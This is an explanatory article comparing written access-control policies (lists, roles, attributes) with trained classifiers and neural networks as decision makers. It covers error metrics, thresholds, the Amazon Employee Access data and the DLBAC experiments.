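# Trained models and explicit policies as access-control decision makers

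## How rules and trained models decide an access request

Access control is the part of computer security that determines whether a user may perform an operation on a resource, such as reading a file, changing a medical record or running a program. It is separate from authentication, which checks that users are who they claim to be. Most systems use an explicit policy, a written set of rules, roles or lists from which each decision follows. Since 2006 researchers have also developed learned decision models, which are classifiers, and later neural networks, trained to grant or deny requests directly.

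### Lists, roles and attributes

The simplest explicit policy is an access control list. Each resource has a list of permitted users and the operations each may perform, and the system looks for the requester on that list. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, point out that the real decision is therefore made before any request. The resource's owner considers a person once and adds the name. The name stays unless something prompts the owner to reconsider, so people accumulate permissions over the years. Hu and colleagues wrote the guide at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for US federal agencies, and much of their account of later models is about moving away from managing people one at a time.

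Role-based access control (RBAC), as described in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996), attaches permissions to roles and makes users members of those roles. When someone changes jobs, the administrator changes their membership and leaves the permissions alone. This works well until a decision depends on several things at once. Suppose a hospital wants only staff with recent privacy training, and only at certain locations, to open patient records. Using roles alone, the administrator needs a separate role for each combination, many of them with only a handful of members, a problem administrators call role explosion.

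Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces fixed roles with rules about attributes, which are properties of a user or resource defined for use in access rules, such as department, job title or document type. Rules can also refer to circumstances such as the time of day. One of the NIST guide's examples lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins the department next month gets access as soon as the hospital records her title and department, without a change to the rule. Hu and colleagues treat the older models as, in some ways, special cases of ABAC, with access control lists using only the attribute "identity" and role-based access control using only the attribute "role".

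### One request, decided by a written rule

*Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple rule that a student may read a document belonging to the student's own department. In the paper's notation, the rule is ⟨title=student; type=document; read; department=department⟩. Its parts are a condition on the user, a condition on the resource, the operation, and a constraint relating the user to the resource. In the paper's example, the user student1 has the title "student" and the resource document1 has the type "document". Both belong to the department "cs".

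When student1 asks to read document1, the request goes to the policy enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks access to the document. The enforcement point forwards the request to the policy decision point, which decides whether to grant it. The decision point gets the attributes of student1 and document1 from a policy information point, then checks the request against each part of the rule. The title is "student", the type is "document", the operation is "read", and both departments are cs, so the decision point returns a grant and the enforcement point opens the document. Administrators write, test and store the rules at a separate policy administration point.

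If document1 belonged to the history department, the last check would fail, and with no other rule to permit the request, the system would deny it. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) notes that in most ABAC formalisms, the rules list what is permitted and a default denies the rest, so the policy gives a decision on every request, including ones nobody anticipated.

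The enforcement point does the same work however the decision point reaches its answer. An organisation can therefore replace the rules in the decision point with another method without changing the rest of the system. According to SecurityWeek, NIST's guidance on zero-trust networks, which do not trust a request because of where it comes from, already allows decision points that compute a score as well as those that check criteria.

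### The same request, decided by a classifier

Nobi and colleagues use a neural network to decide access requests from metadata, meaning any recorded property of a user or resource, whether or not it was designed for access control. Their examples include the date an employee joined, logs of past accesses and a customer's spending history. An administrator writing ABAC rules might reduce a customer's join date, spending history and credit history to one attribute, "status = platinum", and write rules about that, whereas the network takes the raw records as input.

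The network learns from authorization tuples, each of which records a user, a resource and the operations that user may perform on it. One tuple in Nobi and colleagues' synthetic data holds user number 1011, resource number 2021, eight metadata values for each, and the digits 1 1 0 1, which mean that the user may perform the first, second and fourth operations but not the third. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs come close to the digits in the tuples.

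When student1 asks to read document1, the decision engine looks up the metadata of both and encodes it as ones and zeros. A common scheme gives every possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. The network takes these columns as input and outputs one probability for each operation. The engine then compares the probability for the requested operation with a decision threshold, which Nobi and colleagues set at 0.5 throughout their experiments. If the probability for "read" is 0.93, the engine grants the request. With a threshold of 0.95, it would deny the same request.

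The network can learn that the student's department must match the document's only from examples. The two departments occupy different columns, so the network has to associate a 1 under "cs" for the student with a 1 under "cs" for the document. It may learn this for cs, which has thousands of tuples, but less reliably for a small department with a dozen. The written rule covers both departments equally well, and it would also cover any department added later. However, the rule covers only what somebody thought to write down. If students on a joint degree also read the history department's documents in practice, the tuples may contain that pattern even though no administrator wrote a rule for it.

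The classifier can err by permitting a request it should have denied (a false grant) or denying one it should have permitted (a false denial). Raising the threshold reduces false grants but increases false denials, so whoever sets it is making security policy, and the same threshold applies to every student and every document.

### Models that help write a policy and models that replace it

Machine learning can also help people produce or maintain an explicit policy. In *Machine Learning in Access Control*, Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from 2006 to the end of 2024 and called this use ML-assisted access control, as distinct from ML-based access control. A model may extract attributes from policy documents written in ordinary English, or monitor access logs for signs that somebody has changed the rules. Much of this work is policy mining, which derives explicit rules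 automatically from access logs or existing permissions. In a 2009 system by Ni and colleagues, a classifier matched users and new applications to existing roles, and its output was still a table of roles. It handled about 70% of the assignments and needed human help with the other 30%.

In ML-based work, the trained model is the policy. In the earliest case in the review, Chang and colleagues (2006) trained a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups of examples) on users' login times and passwords and let it decide who got access. Later researchers used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and then deep networks. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) makes the same distinction between assisting and replacing, and places agents that run on large language models in the replacing category.

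Policy mining and learned decision models are distinguished by what training produces, not by the algorithm. A decision tree, for example, can suggest rules to an administrator or grant requests by itself at the decision point. Policy mining gives the organisation a written policy that a person can read, correct and load into an ordinary decision point. The policy will contain mistakes. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues for the premise that no mining algorithm recovers a policy with complete accuracy and that people have to revise the result. With a learned decision model, the organisation has only the model and its test scores, so it cannot trace a mistake to a particular line of a policy.

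### Counting the errors

A model can score well on one measure and badly on another. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, 200 should be granted and 800 denied. The model assigns each request a probability, and the number of correct grants and denials depends on the threshold.

| Decision threshold | Correct grants | False denials | False grants | Correct denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 80 | 8 | 792 |
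| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 760 |
| 0.1 | 196 | 4 | 240 | 560 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the usual measures come out as follows.

- The false grant rate is the share of requests deserving a denial that the model grants: 40 / 800 = 5%. Machine-learning papers call it the false positive rate, or FPR.
- The true grant rate is the share of requests deserving a grant that the model grants: 180 / 200 = 90%. Its other names are true positive rate (TPR) and recall. The missing 10% are the false denials.
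- Precision is the share of the model's grants that were right: 180 / (180 + 40), or about 82%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true grant rate, 2 × 0.82 × 0.90 / (0.82 + 0.90), or about 0.86. It is high only when both are high.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 94% here, but a system that denied everything would reach 80%. F1 ignores correct denials, so a system that grants everything gets a high F1 if most of the test requests deserve a grant. Precision also depends on the mix of requests. If only 20 of the 1,000 requests deserved a grant, and the model still granted 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it would make 18 correct grants and 49 false ones, and its precision would drop to 27%.

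The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true grant rate against the false grant rate as the threshold varies. The three rows of the table give the points (1%, 60%), (5%, 90%) and (30%, 98%), and joining these to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.96. AUC is also the probability that the model scores a random request that deserves a grant above a random one that deserves a denial, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a system in use has to run at a particular threshold, and one with an AUC of 0.96 could make 8 false grants or 240, depending on that threshold.

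The two error rates cover different groups of requests, so one cannot be inferred from the other. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati compared mined rules with a learner on the same requests. On a document-management policy, with four of the five rule-selection methods they tried, the rules did better on one kind of error and the learner did better on the other. A study that reported only one kind of error could have favoured either the rules or the learner, depending on which kind it reported. The useful figures for access control are therefore the false grant rate and the true grant rate at a stated threshold.

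All these measures describe performance on a sample of requests, but an organisation has other requirements for a decision maker. Auditing requires a way to establish afterwards who got access to what, and why. Policy verification requires a proof that a stated property holds for every possible request, for instance that no student can ever read another department's documents. Administration requires that a deliberate change, such as revoking student1's permission to read document1, takes effect without changing anyone else's permissions. The organisation must also be able to notice and correct drift, a growing mismatch between the decision maker and the organisation's current users, resources or needs.

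### Why anyone would replace the policy

Written rules seem to suit these requirements, but people who propose learned models point to the work that rules take and the state in which administrators leave them. Somebody has to decide which attributes matter, record them for every user and resource, and turn the organisation's intentions into rules. Nobi and colleagues call the design of attributes "at best an art today". They argue that access control has relied on skilled administrators to do this work by hand for more than forty years, and that the administrators cope by cutting corners. Some users end up with access they should not have, because generous permissions mean fewer complaints and less work. Others lack access they need, because somebody tightened security. Nobi and colleagues call the first problem over-provisioning and the second under-provisioning, which correspond to false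 grants and false denials in the table.

Defenders of explicit policies describe the burden in much the same way. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999) says that the risk of leaving outdated access rights in place grows with the number of user-permission pairs someone has to manage, and offers roles as the remedy. The NIST guide recommends attributes but describes at length the work they require. An organisation's written intentions can be ambiguous and hard to put into machine-enforceable form. One organisation's "Job Lead" is another's "Task Lead", and somebody has to maintain the mapping. Hu and colleagues say that ABAC does not work without a sufficient set of attributes.

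Nobi and colleagues also argue that rules mined from existing permissions tend to reproduce those permissions closely but do poorly on users and resources with unfamiliar attribute values, whereas a neural network predicts new cases well as long as they resemble the training data. This condition matters because an organisation that hires, reorganises and buys new software keeps producing cases that differ from that data.

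A more recent version of the argument puts a language model at the decision point. Zisad and Hasan (2026), in *LLMAC*, cite role explosion, the work of managing attributes, and over- and under-provisioning, and propose a single model to replace lists, roles and attributes. They test it on a system for submitting and grading homework, with conditions that depend on the state of the work, such as that a reviewer may not be the author and that grading may start only after two reviews. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, on synthetic requests and report 98.5% accuracy, against 58.5% for an attribute-based system and 14.5% for a role-based one. However, the correct answers in the dataset came from evaluating seven written policies, so a program that ran those policies would score 100%. The result is therefore weak evidence that written rules cannot handle such workflows.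 It does suggest that a language model can learn a written policy fairly well from examples, and that the rule-based systems in the comparison did not contain the whole policy.

A real organisation that wants to replace its policy with a trained model has to train it on the permissions its administrators granted over the years. If it had a perfect policy to generate answers from, it would have little reason to train a model. Proponents of trained models describe these existing permissions as too generous in some places and too tight in others. A model may correct isolated mistakes if most similar users have the right access. But if a whole department has had too much access for years, the training data present that access as correct, and a model that learns the data well will keep granting it.

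## The Amazon employee access competition and what its scores mean

In 2013 Amazon ran the Employee Access Challenge on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a published dataset. The data recorded decisions from 2010 and 2011, when Amazon staff approved or denied employees' access to resources by hand. Competitors trained a model on some of these decisions and predicted the others.

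OpenML's *Amazon_employee_access* (2015) reproduces the reasons for the competition. New employees discover which access they need when they are blocked, for example when they can't log in to a reporting portal. A supervisor then spends time granting the access, and the process repeats when the employee changes roles. Jiang, Sha and Tian, in *Your Job Role Determines Your Access Privileges*, a student project on the same data, point out that the supervisor also has to avoid granting access the employee doesn't need. Amazon held the competition to find models that would set employees' access automatically as they entered and left roles, but this isn't evidence that it ever used such a model.

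### The data

Each row records one decision, 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, along with nine fields.

| Field | What it records | Distinct values in the training file |
|---|---|---|
| RESOURCE | The resource | 7,518 |
| MGR_ID | The employee's manager | 4,243 |
| ROLE_ROLLUP_1 | A broad grouping of roles, such as US Engineering | 128 |
| ROLE_ROLLUP_2 | A second grouping, such as US Retail | 177 |
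| ROLE_DEPTNAME | The department | 449 |
| ROLE_TITLE | The job title | 343 |
| ROLE_FAMILY_DESC | A longer description of the role family | 2,358 |
| ROLE_FAMILY | The role family | 67 |
| ROLE_CODE | A code for the role | 343 |

Amazon replaced every value with a number to keep the data anonymous. In the first row, someone approved access to resource 39353 for an employee whose manager is number 85475. The numbers are only labels, so their size means nothing. FastML, a machine-learning blog that covered the competition while it was running, found that ROLE_CODE duplicates ROLE_TITLE, which leaves eight useful fields. None of them identifies the employee, so a model can't distinguish two people with the same manager and job details.

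The training file has 32,769 rows, with 30,872 approvals and 1,897 denials. OpenML's copy of the data, *amazon_employee_access* (2022), has the same counts. The test file has another 58,921 rows without the decisions, according to *amazon* in the documentation for CatBoost, a machine-learning library that includes both files.

The training set has only about four rows per resource, and since only 1,897 rows are denials, at least 5,621 of the 7,518 resources have none. For those resources, a model has to learn which requests to deny from decisions about other resources.

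### How the winning entry worked

Paul Duan and Benjamin Solecki won the competition and published their code. Most of the work in their *Amazon Access Challenge Starter Code* goes into preparing the fields, and the models are standard.

The first step was to combine fields. Logistic regression, one of the models they used, gives each column a weight, adds up the weights of the columns that apply to a request and turns the sum into a probability. If the columns represent only single values, resource 39353 adds the same amount to the sum whichever department the employee works in. A column for "resource 39353 and department 123472" lets the model learn that this department gets this resource. It works roughly like a written rule with two conditions. The eight original fields give 28 pairs and 56 triples, making 92 fields to choose from in total.

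Using all 92 fields would produce a huge number of columns, many of which would apply to only one row. The code therefore chose fields greedily. It tried each field alone and kept the one that gave the best AUC on rows held back from training. It then added the next best field, one at a time, until adding another no longer helped. The four selections stored in the code contain 18 to 28 fields each.

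Solecki also put every value or combination that occurred once into one shared category, and every one that occurred twice into another. A model can't learn much about a combination it has seen once, but grouping rare combinations lets it learn how requests containing them tend to turn out. Writing as bensolucky, he calls this his most critical change to the code he started from, which another competitor, Miroslaw Horbal, had shared on the forum.

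For models based on decision trees, Duan and Solecki added counts, such as how often each value occurs, how many different resources appear under a manager, and what share of a department's rows concern the requested resource. They computed these counts over the training and test rows together. The test rows had no answers to reveal, but including them gave the models information about the requests they would be tested on. A decision point in use has no data on future requests, so an organisation would have to compute the counts from past requests only, and the model might do worse.

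Duan then averaged the outputs of 14 models. Five were logistic regressions, five were random forests and four used gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Solecki built a separate set of models in a similar way. They put both sets of outputs on a common scale and blended them, weighting Duan's two thirds and Solecki's one third.

Simple averages of several models' predictions did surprisingly well in this competition. *kaggle amazonaccess*, by another competitor, describes an attempt at stacking, which trains a further model to decide how much weight to give each of the original models. Stacking always improved the score in his own tests and lowered it on the leaderboard. Jiang and colleagues compared an equal-weight average with two methods of learning the weights, and the equal-weight average did best on their test data. With so few denials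 to learn from, learned weights can easily fit chance patterns in the training rows.

The top scores were close together. CLIST, a site that collects competition results, lists an AUC of 0.90 for 189th place, so the winners scored at least that. Early in the competition, FastML estimated that 0.875 would put a competitor comfortably in the top fifth, and its own first attempt, a quick linear model, was in fourth place at the time. Elaborate preparation and blending clearly improved a competitor's rank but probably raised AUC only modestly.

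### Comparing scores from different tests

Researchers still use the dataset to compare methods, but their scores are often not comparable with those on the Kaggle leaderboard. Kaggle's entrants could train on all 32,769 labelled rows, and Kaggle scored them on another 58,921 rows whose labels it withheld. People who have only the labelled file must split it into training and test sets. TabBen's *Amazon Employee Access Dataset*, part of a benchmark for models that learn from tables, uses 80% of the labelled rows for training and 20% for testing, with the same proportion of denials in each part. OpenML mostly uses ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the rows serves once as the test set. OpenML's 2015 description says that the original training and test sets were merged, but its version has exactly as many rows as Kaggle's training file.

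TabBen's test part contains about 6,550 rows, of which only about 380 are denials. With so few denials, chance in the split alone can move an AUC of 0.90 by roughly 0.01 in either direction, so a lead of 0.003 on one split is very weak evidence of a better model. The split may also be easier than Kaggle's test. Kaggle asked for predictions about an unseen set of employees, but the rows do not identify employees, so anyone splitting the labelled file cannot prevent one person's requests from appearing in both the training and test parts.

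### A program that grants everything

Accuracy is close to useless on this dataset. A program that ignores its input and grants every request in the training file matches Amazon's decision on 30,872 of the 32,769 rows, an accuracy of 94.2%. Its precision is also 94.2% and its true grant rate is 100%, so its F1 is 0.97. But it also grants all 1,897 requests that Amazon denied, a false grant rate of 100%, so it provides no access control. Its F1 is 0 when calculated for the denials instead of the grants.

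OpenML lists results for several simple trained models. Some heavily simplified decision trees have an error rate of 6% and an AUC of 0.50, the same as a program that grants every request. Naive Bayes, which treats each field as a separate piece of evidence, is less accurate than the trees, with an error rate of 11%, but its AUC of 0.77 shows that it has learned a good deal about which requests Amazon denied.

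A third learner copies the decision on the most similar past request. Its error rate is again 6%, with an AUC of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.44. Kappa measures how far two sets of decisions agree beyond what chance would produce, and is 0 for the program that grants everything. Since 5.8% of the rows are denials, the error rate and kappa imply that the learner granted roughly half of the requests that Amazon had denied. This is clearly better than granting everything, but it would probably alarm a security team.

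### Two models with the same AUC

AUC avoids the base-rate problem because it depends only on how a model ranks approved requests against denied ones, however many there are of each. The training file has 30,872 approved requests and 1,897 denied ones, which form about 58.6 million pairs of one approved and one denied request. A model with an AUC of 0.90 ranks about 52.7 million of these pairs correctly. The program that grants everything ties on every pair, and each tie counts as half, so its AUC is 0.50.

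However, two models can make the same number of ranking mistakes in very different parts of the ranking. Suppose model A scores 80% of the approved requests above all other requests, and ranks the remaining 20% in random order among the denied ones. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Model B scores 80% of the denied requests below all other requests, and ranks the remaining 20% in random order among the approved ones. Its AUC is also 0.90.

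The threshold for model A naturally goes just below its top group, and the threshold for model B just above its bottom group. The table below shows the results with the numbers of approvals and denials in Amazon's training file. Its last two columns give the weighted total of the errors, counting each false denial as 1.

| Decision maker | AUC | False grants | False denials | Cost if a false grant costs 1 | Cost if a false grant costs 50 |
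|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everything | 0.50 | 1,897 | 0 | 1,897 | 94,850 |
| Deny everything | 0.50 | 0 | 30,872 | 30,872 | 30,872 |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0 | 6,174 | 6,174 | 6,174 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 379 | 0 | 379 | 18,950 |

If false grants and false denials are equally harmful, model B is excellent and model A is worse than granting everything. If a false grant does 50 times as much harm as a false denial, model A is about three times as good as model B. Moving model B's threshold doesn't solve this problem, because cutting its false grant rate from 20% to 1% would mean denying 95% of legitimate requests.

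Kaggle's leaderboard would have ranked these two models equally. Competitors submitted scores without having to decide which requests to grant, so a leaderboard position doesn't determine how many false grants an entry would make in use.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

An organisation that can put rough costs on the two errors can calculate where the threshold should be. Let p be the probability that a request deserves a grant, c_FG the cost of a false grant and c_FD the cost of a false denial. Granting the request is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FG. Denying it is a mistake with probability p, and the expected cost is p × c_FD. Granting is cheaper when

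(1 − p) × c_FG < p × c_FD,

which rearranges to

p > c_FG / (c_FG + c_FD).

If a false grant and a false denial do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5. Nobi and colleagues used 0.5 throughout their experiments, which amounts to assuming equal harm. If a false grant does 50 times as much harm as a false denial, the threshold is 50/51, or about 0.98.

That is a high threshold for this dataset. Without any information about a request, the chance that Amazon approved it is 94.2%, below the 98% threshold, so the system should deny it. Likewise, in the table, denying everything has a lower cost than granting everything at a cost ratio of 50. The two are equally good at a ratio of about 16, because there are about 16 approvals for each denial. Above that ratio, the system should grant a request only if the model gives it a higher-than-average chance of approval.

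A false grant for the payroll database does more damage than one for a meeting-room calendar, so an organisation can give each resource its own threshold. Estimating the harm from each kind of error is hard. A false denial usually delays an employee and takes up a few minutes of a supervisor's time, whereas most false grants do no harm and a very few do an enormous amount.

The formula also works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 98% of the requests to which the model gives 0.98 deserve a grant. A high AUC does not guarantee this. Squaring every probability would leave the order of the requests and the AUC unchanged, but a request at 0.985 would drop to 0.97 and the system would deny it. FastML skipped the usual step of turning its model's scores into probabilities because AUC depends only on the ranking.

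Duan and Solecki's entry isn't calibrated either, and didn't need to be. Their logistic regressions gave the rare class extra weight in training, so that each denial counted for about as much as 16 approvals, which lowers the predicted probabilities of approval. A request with a real 98% chance of approval would score about 0.75, even if the model were otherwise perfect, and a threshold of 0.98 would reject it. The final blend then rescales the outputs around their average, so they are no longer probabilities. An organisation could correct this by checking what share of requests at each score were approved, using decisions the model has not seen. But it would need many such decisions, because the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 is one denial in every hundred requests.

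An earlier Amazon competition did score entries by cost. According to KDnuggets' *Amazon Access Data Science Competition* (2012), models had to output true or false for each employee and resource, minimising the cost of adding and removing access over a period as employees' attributes changed. This is closer to what an organisation cares about than AUC is, but it can miss excess access. Missing access gets counted because the employee will ask for it, which creates an action. An employee with too much access may never mention it, and the error adds nothing to the measured cost if nobody removes the access.

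### What the approvals and denials record

So far "false grant" has meant granting access that Amazon denied. But the labels record only what supervisors decided, and supervisors can be too generous for the same reasons as the administrators Nobi and colleagues describe. The dataset doesn't include the supervisors' reasons, so a 0 could mean that the access was dangerous or merely that the employee didn't need it.

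Even a small share of mistaken approvals matters, because approvals far outnumber denials. Suppose all the denials were right but 2% of the approvals, or 617 of them, were mistakes. Then 2,514 requests really deserved a denial. A model that reproduced Amazon's decisions perfectly would have an AUC of 1 and a measured false grant rate of 0, but it would grant 617 of those 2,514 requests, a real false grant rate of about 25%. A better model that denied all 617 would be scored as making 617 false denials. More test data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same sort of supervisor produced the test labels. Someone would have to independently review a sample of the approvals.

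The records also cover only requests that somebody made. FastML remarks that Amazon employees apparently usually get the access they ask for. Presumably this is partly because people don't bother asking for things they have no use for or know they can't have. The 94% approval rate applies only to the requests they did make. A model that sets up a new employee's access automatically must instead consider every resource in the company, including thousands the employee would never have requested.

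Suppose a new employee needs 20 of the 7,518 resources, and the model has a false grant rate of 5%, which would look respectable in a test. If the rate were the same for resources nobody had requested, the employee would start work with about 375 permissions they should not have. The real rate might be much lower, because many of those resources are obviously irrelevant to the job, or higher, because the model never saw a decision of that kind in training. The competition data can't show which. They are better evidence about a model that helps a supervisor answer incoming requests than about the kind Amazon said it wanted, which grants access in advance.

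### Amazon's other dataset

Researchers also use a second Amazon dataset, which is easy to confuse with the Kaggle data. *Amazon Access Samples* (2011), in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, is an anonymised sample of the access that Amazon employees held. Ken Montanez created it, and the repository lists 30,000 instances and 20,000 features.

One file has a row for each user. Each row begins with the user's ID and eleven attributes, including manager, department, location, job title and job code. After these come thousands of columns for resources and groups, with a 1 where the user has access and a 0 where they don't, and columns for the systems a user may be supporting. Each user has values in fewer than 10% of the columns. Each line of the other file records that a user gained or lost access to a resource or group, with the dates of the request and the authorization.

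The UCI history includes removals, which the Kaggle data lack, so researchers can use it to study how permissions change. But it contains no denials. A 0 means only that the user doesn't have the access, perhaps because someone refused it or because the user never asked. A researcher who treats these zeros as denials when training a classifier assumes that everyone at Amazon had exactly the access they should have had. This is a stronger assumption than the one behind the Kaggle labels, where a person at least looked at each request.

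User attributes can also contain too little information to reproduce existing access. Suppose ten employees have the same manager, department, location, title and other recorded attributes, and seven of them can open a certain resource. Any decision maker that uses only those attributes has to treat all ten alike, so it can match the current access of at most seven. Neither a better learning algorithm nor more careful written rules can raise that limit. The three mismatches may be errors that should be corrected, or they may reflect something the attributes leave out, such as a project that only those seven employees work on.

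The UCI file includes each user's ID, which offers a way around this limit. A model that uses the ID as an input can memorise which seven employees have access and match all ten permissions. But it has then learned something close to an access control list, which doesn't help decide whether an eleventh employee who joins the team should have access.

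## Neural networks that grant and deny, and their accuracy against mined rules

Researchers have had little real data for testing learned decision models. A 2025 review by Nobi and colleagues lists twelve papers on models that decide access requests or on ways of updating or attacking such models. Five of the twelve used public records from a real organisation. That organisation was Amazon in all five, and only one of them also used a second source.

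Most of the evidence that a neural network can beat rules comes from one of those five papers, in which Nobi and colleagues proposed Deep Learning Based Access Control (DLBAC) in 2022. DLBAC beat mined rules, mostly on synthetic data.

### The models before DLBAC

In 2006, Chang and colleagues trained a support vector machine to sort people into groups. *Towards Machine Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, 2022) describes the procedure. An administrator chose a login time and a password for each user, and the system converted these into training patterns. When somebody logged in, the trained machine assigned them to a group, which determined their access. This is partly authentication, since the password is an input to the decision. According to the 2025 review, Chang and colleagues evaluated the system with its training data, so the result doesn't show how it would classify a login pattern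 that wasn't in that data.

In 2019 Cappelletti and colleagues compared four standard classifiers on the two Amazon datasets and a log from an incident-management process. The classifiers were a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a multi-layer perceptron, which is a basic neural network. Accuracy was high on the incident log but only around 50% on the Amazon data. When they plotted the records so that similar ones appeared close together, the incident log formed well-separated clusters but the Amazon data didn't.

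The 50% figure looks odd because a program that grants everything matches 94% of the decisions in the Kaggle file. Presumably Cappelletti and colleagues balanced the grants and denials, or used a measure that counts both classes equally, in which case random guessing would score 50%. The Kaggle entrants did much better than chance on the same records, largely by combining fields, so the poor result probably reflects how the data were presented to the classifiers as well as the data themselves. The perceptron performed best on sparse records, but Cappelletti and colleagues worried that nobody could explain or verify its decisions.

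Liu, Du and Wang (2021) proposed the decision engine EPDE-ML in *Efficient Access Control Permission Decision Engine Based on Machine Learning* to make access decisions faster. An ordinary decision point may have to check a request against many rules, which slows down large systems. EPDE-ML converts the request into a vector of numbers, and a random forest classifies it as permitted or denied. A separate phase updates the forest when the policy changes. According to the 2025 review, EPDE-ML achieved an AUC of 0.975 and an accuracy of 92.6% on Amazon's data, with a decision time of about 0.115 seconds regardless of policy size.

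The constant decision time is an advantage for an organisation with a huge policy. The accuracy is less impressive, because if the test had the original mix of approvals and denials, granting every request would have scored higher, at 94%. The AUC is far above the 0.90 that earned 189th place on Kaggle, where the leading scores were close together, so the test was probably easier than Kaggle's, or the data was prepared differently. Liu, Wang and Du (2024), in *Big Data Access Control Mechanism Based on Two-Layer Permission Decision Structure*, later proposed a two-layer decision mechanism that considers both the security and the availability of resources.

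All these models need past decisions to learn from. Karimi and colleagues (2021) designed a system for places that don't have any, such as a smart home. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its decisions according to feedback. The authorization engine decides a request, and a person indicates whether the decision was right. To speed up learning, Karimi and colleagues proposed four ways of using the hierarchy of attribute values to give the model a starting point. For example, it might base its first decisions about children on what it has learned about family members in general. They tested the system on hand-written policies, randomly generated ones and Amazon's records.

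When an access-control model learns from feedback, every mistake it makes while learning is an actual false grant or false denial. The feedback is also likely to be lopsided, since people report missing access more readily than excess access.

### How DLBAC turns metadata into a decision

DLBAC's encoding represents user and resource metadata as a two-dimensional array of ones and zeros, with one row for each field. On the synthetic data, each possible value has its own column. The Amazon fields have too many values for this, so Nobi and colleagues wrote each value as a binary number instead. Amazon's 7,518 resources would need 7,518 columns under the first scheme but only 13 under the second, because 13 binary digits can distinguish 8,192 values. The binary encoding uses much less memory, but unrelated resources may share most of their digits, and the network has to learn to ignore the similarity.

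The array then goes into a deep neural network. Nobi and colleagues tried three existing designs developed for image recognition. ResNet adds the input of a group of layers back to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Xception splits the usual image filter into two steps that require less computation. The ResNet version had 8 layers for the Amazon data and the two smallest synthetic datasets, and 50 layers for the other six.

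An image network can learn this task because its deeper layers combine information from the whole array. It isn't an obvious fit, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object, while neighbouring columns in the array are just values that happen to have adjacent numbers. The three designs performed similarly, and Nobi and colleagues say that DLBAC does not depend on any particular architecture.

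A single pass through the network gives the probabilities for all the operations. Training uses a loss function called binary cross-entropy. For one operation, with y = 1 if the tuple grants it and y = 0 if not, and p the network's probability of a grant, the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If the tuple grants the operation, the loss is 0.07 when the network outputs 0.93 and 2.30 when it outputs 0.10. If the tuple denies the operation, an output of 0.90 also gives a loss of 2.30, so a false grant counts as much as an equally confident false denial. Training reduces this loss over at most 60 passes through the data and stops early after five passes in a row without improvement. DLBAC then makes its decisions with a threshold of 0.5, which also treats the two errors as equally harmful.

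### Two Amazon datasets and eight synthetic ones

Nobi and colleagues took the 32,769 labelled rows from Amazon's Kaggle data, and the seven most requested permissions and 4,224 users from the UCI data. About 75% of the resulting UCI tuples are "denials", which means only that the user lacked the permission.

The eight synthetic datasets come from a method adapted from Xu and Stoller's work on policy mining. The method first generates attributes and a set of rules. It then creates users who satisfy each rule, along with resources that at least one of those users may operate on. Finally, it creates a tuple for each user and resource that satisfy a rule and records the permitted operations. Each dataset has 4,500 to 6,000 users, 4,500 to 7,194 resources, and 10,964 to 32,557 tuples.

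The first versions of the synthetic data were too easy. When Nobi and colleagues plotted them, tuples with the same permissions formed distinct clusters, and a rule miner could have written one rule for each. In the same kind of plot, Amazon's approvals and denials overlap heavily. To make the synthetic data harder, Nobi and colleagues limited each metadata field to between 6 and 20 values, so that many users would look alike, and hid some of the fields in six of the eight datasets. The rules in those six use between 10 and 13 fields for each user and each resource, but the networks, the other classifiers and the rule miners received only the first eight.

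Nobi and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the tuples in each dataset and tested it on the other 20%. They describe the test data as entirely unseen, but although the tuples were new, many of the users in them may not have been. The smallest synthetic dataset has only about 2.4 tuples per user and the largest about 5.4, and if the split was by tuple, many users appear in both parts. The network doesn't take the user's number as an input, but eight fields with at least six values each allow more than 1.6 million combinations, enough to single out most of 4,500 users. The test scores may therefore better reflect accuracy on new requests from existing staff than on requests from new staff.

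### How accurate the network was

DLBAC had a higher F1 score than the other classifiers on all eight synthetic datasets. Its improvement over a random forest was statistically significant on seven of them and ranged from 0.03 to 0.09 on those with many tuples. A support vector machine and a shallower neural network with four hidden layers did worst.

The two synthetic datasets with no hidden fields are also the two smallest, so the network's larger advantage elsewhere may come from either having more data or coping better with missing information. The random forest and the support vector machine also ran with their software's default settings. Tuning might have closed some of a 0.03 gap, though probably not a gap of 0.09.

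DLBAC had no clear advantage on Amazon's data. All the methods had a high F1 on the Kaggle data, but so does a program that grants every request. DLBAC's false grant rate there was also high. On the UCI data, its true grant rate was fairly low, partly because some users with identical attributes have different permissions.

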